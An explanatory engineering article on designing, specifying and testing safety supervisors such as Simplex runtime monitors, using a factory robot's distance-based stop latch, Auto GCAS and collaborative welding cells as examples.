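# Showing that a safety supervisor is correctly implemented and effective

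## What a safety supervisor does and what must be shown about it

A safety supervisor is a component that watches another system and slows it, stops it or takes over from it when a hazard is near. *Sound Development of Safety Supervisors* (Gleirscher, Plecher and Peleska, 2022) defines supervisors as controllers that enforce safety properties by keeping a system in a safe state or returning it to one. Other papers call them runtime monitors, checkers or safety monitors, and aerospace engineers call the whole arrangement run time assurance. The supervised system may be a motion planner, a neural network that steers a vehicle, or a human pilot. It is usually too complex to verify fully, which is why engineers add a supervisor.

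Some supervisors are already in service. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes an incident over Arizona in May 2016, when a student pilot in an F-16 fighter lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS, a supervisor that predicts collisions with the ground, rolled the wings level, pulled the nose up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

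A simpler example is a factory robot that works beside people, with a sensor that measures the distance to the nearest person. The supervisor slows the robot when someone is near and stops it when they are closer still. The robot then stays stopped until an operator resets it. Hobbs and colleagues call a supervisor latched if it holds its response until a separate release condition is met, and unlatched if it returns control as soon as the trigger clears. The robot's stop is latched, which is consistent with *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE). Under that guidance, a protective trip should not reset itself unless someone has justified the exception.

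Whoever builds this supervisor must show that its code meets its specification and that it makes people near the robot safer. These two claims need different evidence.

### The Simplex arrangement

A common way to build a supervisor is the Simplex architecture, which *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes for a mobile robot. It has three components. A high-performance controller runs the system in normal operation; it may be complex and adaptive, and it has no guarantees. A high-assurance controller keeps the system stable and safe, possibly with lower performance. A decision module monitors the system's state and the high-performance controller's proposed actions. It switches to the high-assurance controller when those actions may lead to unsafe behaviour, and switches back once the system is safe and stable. In the factory, the high-performance controller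 is the planner that moves the robot quickly from task to task, the high-assurance controller is a simple braking routine, and the decision module compares a distance with two thresholds. The supervisor consists of the braking routine and the decision module.

In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha uses a sorting problem to explain the principle of "using simplicity to control complexity". Suppose an engineer has proved that a slow program, Bubble Sort, is correct, and also has a fast program that nobody has managed to verify. The two run in separate virtual machines. The fast program can rearrange the list only through a small verified object, which prevents it from adding, deleting or altering items. When it finishes, a check runs through the list once to confirm that the items are in order. If the check fails, or if a timer runs out first,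 Bubble Sort sorts the list instead. The output is therefore correct whatever the fast program does, and would be correct even if a human did the fast sorting by hand.

Control is harder to check than sorting because often nobody can tell whether a steering command is correct. Sha's supervisor therefore checks only that the simple controller could still recover from the state the command leads to. It rejects any command that might lead out of this recoverable region. Sha finds the same idea in the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one based on control laws from the 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of flight that the 747 laws can stabilise.

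A safety supervisor is economically attractive because, as Hobbs and colleagues point out, verifying it does not get harder as the supervised system grows more complex, and engineers need not repeat the work each time that system changes. A factory could replace the robot's planner every month and keep the evidence about its supervisor, provided that the new planner does not invalidate the supervisor's assumptions about speed, load and braking. This matters most where the supervised system is a neural network. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, treat their networks as untrustworthy by definition and do not rely on them for the safety guarantees. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, propose a Simplex layer for vehicles and robots that incorporate large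 language and vision models.

But safety now depends mostly on the small component, so Hobbs and colleagues ask "who checks the checker?" Part of the answer is to keep the switching logic simple and the response predictable. Sha adds that someone must verify that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple component, that the simple component runs on time, and that it still works under every fault the designers have assumed possible. The safety argument holds only if the decision module and the safe controller execute in every control cycle, as *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) observes, so a crash of the operating system underneath them breaks it. Nesti and colleagues address this by running the neural network and the safety functions in two isolated domains on one chip, so that a fault or an attack in the network's domain cannot reach the safety functions.

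The high-assurance controller, which serves as the backup, does not always have to be verified in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, proved that checks during operation can replace that verification. The backup proposes a plan, and a monitor tests whether the plan is safe before the system relies on it. If a new plan fails, the system follows the last one that passed. In one of their case studies, neural-network controllers prevented collisions among groups of simulated F-16s, although the controllers occasionally issued unsafe commands. In this design, the monitor and the model it uses to predict motion must be verified instead of the backup controller.

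### Sensing, decision and response

A supervisor can fail even when its logic is sound, because it also relies on a sensor and an actuator. HSE divides protection systems into sensors, logic and actuators, and counts the electricity, air or cooling water they need as part of the system.

A sensor can break, freeze at its last reading or lose its view. It can also measure the wrong thing accurately. HSE gives the example of a stirrer in a chemical reactor, where measuring torque will reveal that the blades have come off but measuring shaft speed will not. If the robot's distance reading freezes while the floor is empty, the supervisor goes on treating the floor as empty after someone has walked in. Hobbs and colleagues describe a separate failure monitor that looks for stale or failed signals and prevents the supervisor from acting on them. The right response to such a fault depends on the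 machine. The robot can simply stop, at the loss of some working time. Auto GCAS cannot stop an aircraft in mid-air, and a manoeuvre based on a faulty navigation unit might roll the jet upside down and pull it into the ground. Its requirements therefore forbid automatic recovery when a supporting subsystem has failed, which leaves the pilot without the protection.

The software faults are in the decision step: a wrong threshold, a reversed comparison, a latch that releases by itself, or a correct answer that arrives too late. Switching can also cause problems, and Nesti and colleagues warn that alternating between two controllers can make a system unstable. Extra caution is not a complete remedy, because a robot that stops whenever anybody enters the building can't do its work. According to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*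 (2026), the success of Simplex depends on switching logic that is safe and still lets the system perform.

The response must also work. The decision module may issue a stop command at the right time, but a worn-out brake may fail to carry it out. HSE describes actuators as "frequently the most unreliable part of the tripping process" and recommends fail-safe designs, in which loss of power or signal puts the actuator into its safe position. The response itself can also cause harm. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a robot physically connected to another, where a sudden manoeuvre may damage one or both. They suggest an interlock monitor that blocks the manoeuvre in such conditions.

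Tests of the supervisor's code examine the decision part and little else. A worn brake passes them every time.

### Conformance and effectiveness

Conformance is agreement between the supervisor's code and its specification. Gleirscher and colleagues define this exactly by writing the required behaviour as a reference model, a finite-state machine in which each transition pairs an input with an output. The code conforms if it is observationally equivalent to the model, meaning that both produce the same outputs for every sequence of inputs. For the factory robot, the inputs are distance readings and presses of the reset button, and the outputs are commands to run, slow or stop. The comparison covers only these inputs and outputs, and does not include people or brakes.

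A supervisor's effectiveness is how much it reduces harm in a particular system and setting, compared with the same robot running unsupervised. Gleirscher and colleagues build this comparison into their design method. In their example, an operator and a robot share a workcell with a spot welder. Their model assigns probabilities to what the operator and the robot may do, and they represent the unsupervised case by letting the supervisor idle at every step. They can then state requirements such as an upper limit on the probability of an accident. If a factory moves the supervisor to a heavier robot that takes longer to brake, the supervisor may no longer be effective, even though its code conforms to its specification as well as before.

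Flawless code can therefore still fail to protect anyone. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a vehicle heading for an obstacle at distance *d* and speed *v*, with a maximum deceleration of one unit. The vehicle needs a distance of *v*²/2 to stop, so it can avoid the obstacle only while *v*² is at most 2*d*. Once *v*² exceeds 2*d*, a collision is inevitable, even though nothing has gone wrong yet. At speed 2, for example, the vehicle needs two units of distance to stop. If the specification sets the braking point at one unit, a perfect implementation will brake there and the vehicle will hit the obstacle at a speed of about 1.4. Similarly, if the factory robot's stopping threshold is shorter than its braking distance, the code will pass every test against the specification and the robot will still strike the person.

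Faulty code can look fine for months. Suppose the specification requires the robot to stop whenever a reading is "close", but the programmer made it stop only when a reading changes from "near" to "close". The robot stops for everyone who walks up to it, because their approach produces that change. If someone steps out from behind a pillar and the first reading is already "close", the robot does not stop. This doesn't happen on an ordinary day, so any number of ordinary days would leave the fault hidden. The problem is worse for supervisors that rarely have to act. HSE describes operation as low-demand when a safety function has to work no more than once a year, so a year without accidents is at most one trial. Some faults are harmless. Code that stops the robot slightly earlier than the specification requires does not conform, but it still protects people.

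HSE analysed 34 incidents involving control systems. According to FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*, the primary cause was inadequate specification in 44% of cases, changes after commissioning in 20%, design and implementation in 15%, operation and maintenance in 15%, and installation and commissioning in 6%. The sample is small, it covers control systems in general, and the analysis dates from 1995, although HSE's *Out of control* (2003) maintained that the lessons still applied. Even so, proving that the code matched its specification would not have addressed inadequate specification, the largest group of causes.

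Aviation has a similar division. *Understanding the Overarching Properties* (Holloway, 2019) explains three properties that a working group sponsored by the US Federal Aviation Administration proposed as a sufficient basis for approving a product for use on aircraft. Correctness, which is close to conformance, means that the implementation is correct with respect to its defined intended behaviour under foreseeable operating conditions. Intent means that the defined behaviour is correct and complete with respect to what the stakeholders want. Innocuity means that any part of the implementation beyond the defined behaviour has no unacceptable impact. Effectiveness overlaps with Intent but asks for more, since a supervisor could be specified exactly as the stakeholders want and still reduce harm very little.

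Verification and validation are older terms for nearly the same distinction. Luckcuck (2021), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, repeats the software engineer Barry Boehm's version, in which verification answers the question "Am I building the product right?" and validation answers "Am I building the right product?" Showing conformance is verification, and showing effectiveness is mostly validation. But if the requirements specify the desired reduction in harm, checking that figure also counts as verification.

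### Missed demands, false alarms and testability

A demand is a situation in which the supervisor should intervene. A missed demand is one where it intervenes too late or not at all. This is broader than what Hobbs and colleagues call a missed detection, in which the monitor fails to detect an imminent violation. For example, a worn brake causes missed demands even when the monitor detects every violation. HSE measures the reliability of rarely used protection by its probability of failure on demand. A false alarm is an intervention when none was needed. If the null hypothesis is "no collision is imminent", a false alarm is a Type I error and a missed detection is a Type II error.

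Moving the robot's stopping threshold outwards gives fewer missed demands but more false alarms, and how far to move it depends on how much harm each does. Hobbs and colleagues contrast lift doors with fighter aircraft. A lift should almost never fail to detect a person in the doorway, and a needless stop matters little because people can take the stairs. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot thought that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to switch the system off, and it would then miss every demand. To decide which recoveries count as false, the developers used a 1995 study in which pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, they decided that a recovery that begins with less than 1.5 seconds to spare does not count as false, because an alert pilot would already have acted.

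Testability is how easily engineers can put a component into any state of interest and see what it does there. *How Testable is Business Software?* (2020) traces these two properties, controllability and observability, to control theory. If engineers can put the robot's supervisor into its stopped state only by having a person walk up to a moving robot, controllability is poor, and few people will run the test often. Observability is poor if the brake signal is the only visible output, because an observer cannot tell whether the supervisor has latched or still detects somebody nearby, so a broken latch may go unnoticed. *Improving the Testability of Object-oriented Software during Testing and Debugging Processes* (2013) quotes a standard definition that extends the term to requirements, which are testable if their wording lets someone set criteria and check whether the component meets them.

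### Which evidence serves which claim

Engineers gather evidence for conformance by comparing the code with a model, which they can do without a robot. They can prove mathematically that the two agree, or run a complete test suite, a finite set of tests that, under stated assumptions, every correct implementation passes and every incorrect one fails. Gleirscher and colleagues use a complete test suite, and for code that satisfies their assumptions, passing it is equivalent to a proof.

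Evidence for effectiveness has to cover the sensor, the brake and the people, or credible models of them. It comes from trials of the whole system, deliberate fault injection, comparisons with and without the supervisor, and service records. Nesti and colleagues provide some of this evidence for an inverted pendulum and a small rover. Their fallback prevented faults in the learning component from causing failures, but this was shown only on these two machines. Zheng and colleagues warn that a model's strong benchmark performance does not establish that the integrated system behaves correctly or fails safely.

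Evidence that a supervisor reduces harm usually depends on evidence that it is correctly implemented. Most analysis of harm reduction uses a model of the supervisor, because the model is small enough to analyse, but the factory runs the code. If the code conforms to the model, results about the model carry over to the code. Without conformance, an engineer may have shown that some supervisor would protect people near the robot, but not that the installed one does.

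## Writing requirements that a supervisor can be tested against

Testing code against a specification is informative only if the specification is precise enough for the code to fail it. Robotics projects often have no such specification. *The Importance of Safety Invariants in Robustness Testing Autonomy Systems* (Zizyte, Hutchison et al., 2021) describes a Carnegie Mellon University team that tested more than 25 autonomous systems over ten years. Most of these systems had design documents with no safety specification that a tester could use.

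The team corrupted messages inside each system and observed the results. A crash is easy to recognise, but to recognise unsafe behaviour a tester needs invariants, which are properties that must hold at all times, such as a speed limit. Only one of the mature systems, an unmanned ground vehicle, came with a concrete safety specification. The team found 27 distinct bugs in the vehicle and would have missed 22 of them without an invariant checker. For the other systems, the testers worked out simple invariants from functional documents or normal behaviour, and these exposed real faults. One robot's arm could strike another part of the robot. The team reported this bug, but the developers did not fix it, and the robot later damaged the tool on its arm beyond repair. Still, Zizyte and colleagues acknowledge that testers who have to guess the invariants may miss properties that the developers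 intended but never wrote down.

### From a hazard to a requirement

*STPA-driven Multilevel Runtime Monitoring for In-time Hazard Detection* (2022) describes how to derive requirements from potential harms. Engineers list the losses they want to prevent, such as deaths or damaged property, and the hazards that could lead to them. They then derive safety constraints from the hazards and requirements from the constraints. For the factory robot, the loss is an injury, and the hazard is that the robot is still moving when a person comes within its reach. The constraint is that the robot must stop before the person comes within its reach.

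Nobody can test the supervisor against that constraint yet, because it cannot directly observe where people are. It receives distance readings and sends commands. SMOF, a tool from the French laboratory LAAS-CNRS, therefore expresses safety rules only in terms of variables the monitor can observe and interventions it can make. In *SMOF*, Masson (2016) applied the tool to a mobile platform with a robot arm, where the monitor could block the arm or engage the platform's brakes. The hazard analysis had 100 lines with non-zero severity, and the case study used 13 invariants.

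It also helps to define the hazard separately from the sensor reading used to detect it. *Safety Controller Synthesis for Collaborative Robots* (Gleirscher and Calinescu, 2020) does this for the workcell with the spot welder. One condition is true when the operator is actually at the welding spot during welding, and another is true when the range finder reads "close" during welding. An engineer can test the supervisor's code against the second condition. Any difference between the two conditions is a sensing problem, which the code cannot correct.

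A typical vague requirement is "the robot shall stop when a person gets too close". A supervisor cannot be tested against it because it does not define "too close" or set a time limit for stopping. Real designs contain similar requirements. *Offline Runtime Verification of Safety Requirements using CSP* (2020) examines the safety design of MASCOT 6, a robot whose arms mirror the movements of a second pair of arms held by an operator. The design mixed safety properties with descriptions of components, and often stated them abstractly as things the system should or should not do.

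A survey, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), lists what engineers should specify for each condition that they monitor: the assumption or constraint at stake, the signal and its update rate, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and who is responsible for resolving the event. The survey also asks for a condition on resuming work. With illustrative numbers, the requirement for the factory robot could read as follows:

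> The sensor shall report the distance to the nearest person at least every 0.05 seconds. If a reading is 1.225 m or less, or is missing or invalid, the supervisor shall command a stop. Braking shall begin within 0.15 seconds of the person crossing that distance, and the robot shall be stationary within 0.5 seconds. It shall stay stopped until the nearest person is far away and an operator presses reset.

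A tester can now move a dummy across the boundary, time the robot and record a pass or a failure. The update rate matters because a person may cross just after a reading, and waiting for the next one can use up 0.05 of the 0.15 seconds. Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*, saw this effect when they timed a camera system with a flashing lamp. Delays were longest when the lamp flashed just after the camera had captured an image, because most of the processing then had to run twice.

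The quantities also need exact definitions. Zizyte and colleagues found that ArduPilot, an open-source drone platform, could exceed its speed limit while staying within the limit along each axis. A drone that moves at 0.8 m/s along each of two perpendicular axes is travelling at about 1.13 m/s. If the limit is 1 m/s, a requirement that doesn't specify whether it applies to total speed or to speed along each axis will allow this.

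*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui et al., 2026) gives a written requirement from a research cell at Siemens. When a light curtain is interrupted or an emergency stop is pressed, the robot must come to a stable, balanced standstill, because a walking robot would fall over if the supervisor cut its power. The robot must not move again until someone acknowledges a manual reset. The requirement sets no deadline, but a separate timing budget lists each delay between detection and standstill and labels it as specified, configured or measured.

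Ding and colleagues give a worst-case total of about 1.1 seconds, which matches a wireless delay of 39 milliseconds, the top of the range they list. But the wireless link's configured time limit allows up to 192 milliseconds, which would raise the total to almost 1.3 seconds. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers about a quarter of a metre in the extra time. Anyone who sets a deadline from such a budget has to choose between the delay that engineers have observed and the longest one that the system permits.

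### The robot's rules as a table

The stopping requirement covers one event, but the supervisor has to respond correctly to every input. Each input belongs to exactly one of four classes. F means the nearest person is far away and nobody has pressed reset, and R means the nearest person is far away and someone has. N means the nearest person is near, and C means the nearest person is close, whether or not anyone has pressed reset. The supervisor has two states, Run and Latched.

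| State | F (far, no reset) | N (near) | C (close) | R (far, reset pressed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run | go | slow | stop; change to Latched | go |
| Latched | stop | stop | stop | go; change to Run |

Suppose somebody walks up to the robot, walks away and presses reset. The inputs are F, N, C, N, F and R, and the commands are go, slow, stop, stop, stop and go. F produces "go" at the start but "stop" after the person has left, so the supervisor must store whether it has stopped the robot. Reset has no effect while the robot is running or anybody is near it.

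Real cells use similar zones. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a laser scanner with a protective field, where a person's presence stops the robot, and a surrounding warning field, where the robot's speed rises steadily with the person's distance. The factory robot has only one slow speed. It loses some working time as a result, but the supervisor has just three commands, and the table is small enough to generate tests from.

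### Where the stopping threshold comes from

The boundary of class C must be far enough away for the robot to stop before a person reaches it. Bricher and Müller set out the formula in ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work near people. It adds together the distance the person moves, the distance the robot moves before and during braking, and allowances for sensing. With illustrative numbers, the factory robot needs the following distance:

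| Contribution | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Person walks until the robot has stopped | 1.6 m/s × 0.5 s | 0.80 m |
| Robot moves before braking begins | 1.0 m/s × 0.15 s | 0.15 m |
| Robot moves while braking evenly | ½ × 1.0 m/s × 0.35 s | 0.175 m |
| Sensing error | allowance | 0.10 m |
| Total | | 1.225 m |

The person walks for the whole 0.5 seconds, which is 0.15 seconds while the robot reacts and 0.35 seconds while it brakes. The braking distance contains a factor of one half because a robot that slows evenly to zero averages half its initial speed. The full formula also allows for uncertainty about the robot's position and for how far a body part can enter the sensing field before the sensor detects it. The example sets both to zero, which a real installation would have to justify.

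The threshold is only as good as these assumed inputs. Bricher and Müller report that the specification assumes a walking speed of 1.6 m/s when the person's speed isn't measured, and 2.0 m/s at distances below half a metre. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) instead assumes 0.8 m/s because the workspace is small. With its reaction time of 0.08 seconds and stopping time of 0.15 seconds, the person's movement adds 0.18 m to the threshold, and would add twice as much at 1.6 m/s. The sensing allowance depends on the equipment. In Bricher and Müller's tests, depth errors for some body parts exceeded half a metre when the person was six metres from the camera, so an allowance of 0.10 m would be far too small.

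In an extra 0.1 seconds of reaction time, the person and the robot can move 0.26 m closer together, so the delays and the braking need their own requirements. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the 2011 and 2025 editions of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots. The new edition adds functions that limit stopping time and stopping distance, and an interlock for restart and reset.

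Adding a generous margin to every input can make a robot halt unnecessarily. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) attributes unnecessary halts to conservative assumptions, such as a constant human speed. The factory robot, for example, stops for someone standing still 1.2 m away, although 0.80 m of its threshold is there only in case the person is walking.

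The factory can also recover working time by letting the permitted speed depend on distance. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) does this by solving the distance rule for the robot's maximum speed. If the factory robot had already slowed to 0.25 m/s and braked at the same rate, it would need only about 0.53 m. But this smaller distance is not always enough, because someone may step out from behind a pillar while the robot is at full speed. If that person first appears half a metre away, even the larger threshold does not guarantee that the robot will stop in time, so the factory must move the pillar or put up a fence.

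### Choosing a behaviour from a model of the workcell

An engineer can write the table for one hazard by hand, but it is much easier to overlook something when several hazards can occur together. The welding workcell, which Gleirscher and Calinescu based on a manufacturing cell at a British company, has several hazards. For each hazard that the supervisor must handle, they wrote one requirement for making the situation safe and another for resuming work. For example, if the operator enters the safeguarded area while the robot is moving or the welder is active, the welder must switch off and the robot must adjust its speed to the operator's distance. Both return to normal after the operator has left and acknowledged a notification.

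They then represent each hazard as a risk factor, a small state machine with three main phases. The factor is inactive while the hazard is absent, active once it has arisen, and mitigated once the supervisor has dealt with it. It becomes inactive again when normal work resumes. For the factory robot, the factor becomes active when a person comes close to the moving robot, is mitigated while the robot is latched, and becomes inactive again on reset. Three risk factors with three phases each can combine in up to 27 ways, and the supervisor must respond correctly in every combination that can occur.

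To find these responses, Gleirscher and Calinescu build a world model that covers the people, the machines and the supervisor. The model is a Markov decision process, which specifies the possible actions in each state and the probability that each action leads to each next state. In their example, which uses illustrative figures, the operator has a 10% chance of entering the cell while knowing that the robot and the welder are active. The range finder has a 5% chance of failing when the operator enters, and an undetected hazard has a 20% chance of leading to an accident. If these events follow one another, the probability of the sequence is 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.20, or one in a thousand. The model contains many other sequences, and a program called a probabilistic model checker computes the overall probabilities.

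The model leaves the choice open wherever the supervisor has several possible actions, and a candidate behaviour specifies the choice in every such state. The engineer sets limits on risk and on the expected severity of harm, and the model checker searches for a behaviour that gets the most work done within those limits. Stefanakos, Calinescu and Douthwaite (2022), in *Safety Controller Synthesis for a Mobile Manufacturing Cobot*, used probabilistic model checking in this way for a mobile robot that works alongside an operator in a prototype cell.

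Limits on risk are essential. In one of Gleirscher and Calinescu's experiments, the search maximised productivity and the chance of finishing the tasks, without limiting risk or giving any weight to avoiding accidents. The resulting behaviours were free of accidents less often than those chosen for good use of the supervisor.

Gleirscher and Peleska (2021), in *Complete Test of Synthesised Safety Supervisors for Robots and Autonomous Systems*, note that the guarantee of acceptable risk also holds only if the probabilities assumed in the model err on the safe side. If the range finder fails 10% of the time instead of 5%, the sequence above becomes twice as likely, and the chosen behaviour may exceed its limit even though the code is correct.

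### Checking the requirements themselves

Conformance tests cannot reveal a faulty requirement, so engineers need to check the requirements first, including for missing cases. The factory robot's input classes depend on whether the person is within the near boundary, whether the person is within the close boundary, and whether someone has pressed reset. These three conditions give eight combinations, but two are impossible because nobody can be inside the close boundary and outside the near one. Of the remaining six, one belongs to F, one to R, two to N and two to C. Every possible combination therefore has exactly one class, and the rule table has an entry for each class in each state. Gleirscher and Peleska automate a similar calculation by forming all combinations of a model's conditions and keeping those with at least one solution.

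This count assumes that every reading is a number. Software often marks a failed measurement as NaN, short for "not a number", and any test of whether NaN is smaller or larger than another value is false. Suppose the code checks whether the distance is within the close boundary, then whether it is within the near boundary, and otherwise treats the person as far away. It would then treat a failed measurement as a person who is far away. Zizyte and colleagues found a related fault in several systems, where negative or NaN speed commands led to violations of the speed limit. The factory robot's requirement avoids the problem by treating an invalid reading as close.

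Overlapping rules can easily contradict each other. "Slow down when a person is within the near boundary" and "stop when a person is within the close boundary" both apply to somebody one metre away, but they require different commands. Exclusive classes remove this conflict. A subtler conflict arises if the reset button jams. The input then becomes R as soon as the person walks away, and the robot starts by itself, which the latch was meant to prevent. The requirement should therefore count only a press that begins after the person has left.

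Safety can also conflict with usefulness. SMOF searches for rules that keep the system safe and are permissive, meaning that they leave it free enough to do its work. According to LAAS-CNRS's *Safety monitors for critical autonomous systems*, when the search finds no solution, the permissiveness requirement is often too strict. Engineers learn about the conflict before anyone has written code, and they can then relax the requirement or give the monitor another way to intervene.

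Some conditions can never arise. For example, if a workbench stands inside the near boundary and an operator always sits at it, the supervisor never receives F or R. The robot runs slowly until somebody comes close, and then it stays latched, because reset works only when everyone is far away. Each line of the rule table looks reasonable, and the fault appears only when someone compares the table with the floor plan.

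Gleirscher and Calinescu use the model checker to look for such faults. They check that each hazard can occur in the model but is not inevitable, that the process doesn't get stuck partway, and that it can finish a production cycle. Hazards must be able to occur in the model because otherwise every supervisor would appear to prevent them.

These checks cover only conditions that somebody has already thought of. In *Situation coverage*, Alexander, Hawkins and Rae (2015) imagine a delivery robot that leaves the road to avoid a crash and skids across snow towards a group of children. Its designers had considered ice but not snow, so even a full set of tests against the requirements might not have exposed the problem. They recommend listing the elements of the situations a robot could meet, such as terrain, weather and other actors, because the list may bring new cases to mind. In the factory,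 such a list might include someone kneeling below the scanner's beam to pick up a dropped screw. The rule table would class the floor as empty and let the robot run at full speed.

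## Designing the supervisor so that it can be tested and analysed

A programmer can write the factory robot's rule table as eight short lines of code, one for each combination of state and input class, or spread the same behaviour over timers, flags and several threads. Both versions may be correct, but the second is much harder to test. *Testability* (Bennett, 2021) draws on defence and international standards to describe testability as a characteristic of the design, which engineers have to build in from the start. A factory that buys a finished product can do little to make it easier to test.

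### Few states and simple conditions

The robot's supervisor has two states, Run and Latched, and the simplest code keeps the current one in a single variable. If the programmer uses four yes/no flags instead, the flags have 16 combinations, and somebody has to work out what the supervisor does in each. Counters also add states. If the robot stops only after three close readings in a row, to ignore stray reflections, Run splits into three states, for zero, one or two close readings so far. A counter that changes the behaviour only after 1,000 readings adds far more states, and tests with fewer readings would never reach the change.

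Complete testing therefore needs a limit on the number of states in the code. Gleirscher and Peleska use static analysis, which examines code without running it, to check that the supervisor for the welding workcell has as many control states as its reference model. But a supervisor with few states can distinguish only the situations those states represent. Each new hazard also multiplies the number of states, so a fourth risk factor with three phases would raise the workcell's maximum from 27 to 81.

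In each state, exactly one rule should apply to any input. If two rules apply, the result may depend on the order of the lines of code or on which thread runs first, so the same test may pass on one run and fail on another. If none applies, the robot may continue with its last command. Engineers can sometimes prove that neither problem occurs. *A Datalog Hammer for Supervisor Verification Conditions Modulo Simple Linear Arithmetic* (2021) proves that an engine's control unit, whose supervisor consists of logical rules, computes exactly one set of actuator values for every possible set of sensor readings.

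Sharp conditions cause trouble when a reading hovers at a boundary. If somebody stands at the edge of the near zone, small measurement errors switch the robot back and forth between full speed and slow speed. The usual remedy is to speed up only once the person is clearly outside the zone. But then the supervisor must remember that it was running slowly, which requires a third state.

Flat branching puts all the rules at one level, without nested conditions. Gleirscher and Peleska generate C++ code of this kind, in which each rule sets the output and next state for a given current state and event. A single loop selects and runs the rules, so a static check can compare each condition in the code with the corresponding one in the model. Flat code is repetitive, and anyone who edits dozens of similar lines by hand will probably get one wrong, which is a good reason to generate it. The generator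 can also contain mistakes. Gleirscher and Peleska consider it hard, if not infeasible, to verify theirs formally, so they test the code it produces.

### Limited memory and no loops

Copilot, a language that NASA uses to write monitors for experimental drones and rovers, produces C code that uses a fixed amount of memory. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a thermostat that averages the last five temperatures. The code keeps them in a ring buffer, a fixed array in which each new value overwrites the oldest. The application calls a single function to advance the monitor by one reading.

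The generated code contains no loops or recursion, so each call finishes after a limited number of operations and the monitor's memory use does not grow as it runs. This makes it practical to work out the longest time a call can take, and it helped Scott and colleagues to prove, one step at a time, that the C code matches the Copilot program. The monitor also calls functions that the application supplies, such as one that turns on the heating. These need separate analysis because the proof assumes that they do not alter the monitor's memory. The team still used randomised tests and measurements to show that time and memory stayed within bounds for monitors that flew on drones at NASA's Langley Research Center.

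Fixed memory restricts a monitor to conditions that it can calculate from a limited history. The factory robot's latch needs only one stored bit. Using past readings can also slow the response. Suppose the robot's supervisor averaged the last five distance readings, taken 0.05 seconds apart, and somebody stepped out from behind a pillar half a metre away after a run of readings at five metres. The average would fall to 4.1 m, 3.2 m, 2.3 m and 1.4 m, and would drop below the 1.225 m threshold only at the fifth reading. That is 0.2 seconds after the first, but the requirement allows only 0.15 seconds before braking begins. The thermostat's code adds another step of delay because it tests the average before it stores the new reading. A reviewer can spot this because the whole function is only four lines long.

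### Separate stages and settings

*LeanSafeHRC* (Rashid, 2026) divides a monitor for human-robot collaboration into four stages. The first classifies the current situation as safe, warning, danger or emergency. The second determines which actions the safety policy permits at that level, and the third selects the least restrictive of them. The fourth reports the risk level and the action. Engineers can test each stage separately, and Rashid proves properties of the stages and of the whole monitor.

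The first stage also has two parts. One judges the distance, and the other then raises the risk level if speed or force is excessive or there is an emergency signal. In one of Rashid's seven scenarios, a person is too close, and in another, the person is at a safe distance but the contact force is too high. Both lead to "danger" and a protective stop, and only the distance result shows which rule was responsible. Without it, one rule can hide a fault in another during testing. If the distance rule were broken, a test with a nearby person and excessive force would still end in a stop, but a tester could find the fault by reading the distance result.

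The disadvantage is that engineers have more interfaces to define and keep stable. Separating the stages also doesn't give the supervisor memory. Rashid's monitor judges each set of observations without using earlier ones, so its design would need an addition to support the factory robot's latch. Rashid has run the monitor on example data but not on a physical robot.

Rashid keeps the limits on distance, speed and force in a configuration, separate from the decision logic and the current observations. If the factory installs a heavier robot, it can increase the stopping distance without changing the logic or repeating the proofs about it. But the proofs hold for every configuration, including one with a stopping distance of zero, and Rashid leaves the installer to choose suitable values. The factory therefore needs to check the settings separately and record who changes them. The supervisor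 should also load its settings once, at start-up. One of the Copilot monitors takes its thresholds as external inputs, so they could change in flight, although Scott and colleagues expect them to stay constant.

### Test inputs, resets and logs

Testers need to be able to send the supervisor any sequence of inputs and reset it between tests. Gleirscher and Peleska use a test harness that emulates the supervisor's target platform, delivers the inputs and records the outputs. They can test C++ and C# versions against the same reference model, because only the harness's translation of inputs and outputs differs. With a harness like this, a computer could run thousands of input sequences on the factory robot's supervisor without anyone approaching a robot.

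A test reset has to return all of the supervisor's stored state to its initial values. If old distances stay in a buffer, the result of one test may depend on which test ran before it. The operator's reset button can't serve as the test reset, because it works only when everyone is far away and is itself one of the things under test.

These facilities are dangerous in normal service, because anyone who can inject a reading of five metres can hide a person from the supervisor. Removing them before delivery is also unsatisfactory if the factory then runs different code from the code that engineers tested. It is better to build the supervisor as a self-contained module and let the harness replace only the surrounding code that reads the scanner and sends commands. The same module then runs in the test and in the factory, and tests of the whole system cover the surrounding code. Those system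 tests are harder to arrange because, as Bennett warns, inserting faults into real equipment may damage it.

A complete log records every input, state and output with its time, and the version of the code and settings. After an incident, engineers can replay the inputs through the reference model and find the first output that differs from the log. The factory robot's supervisor takes 20 readings per second, or about 1.7 million a day, which at 32 bytes each is about 55 megabytes. The log therefore needs little storage, but writing to a disk can be slow, and the stop command must never wait for it. The log also provides data for measuring false alarms later. It doesn't show people the scanner missed, so counting missed demands requires another record, such as video.

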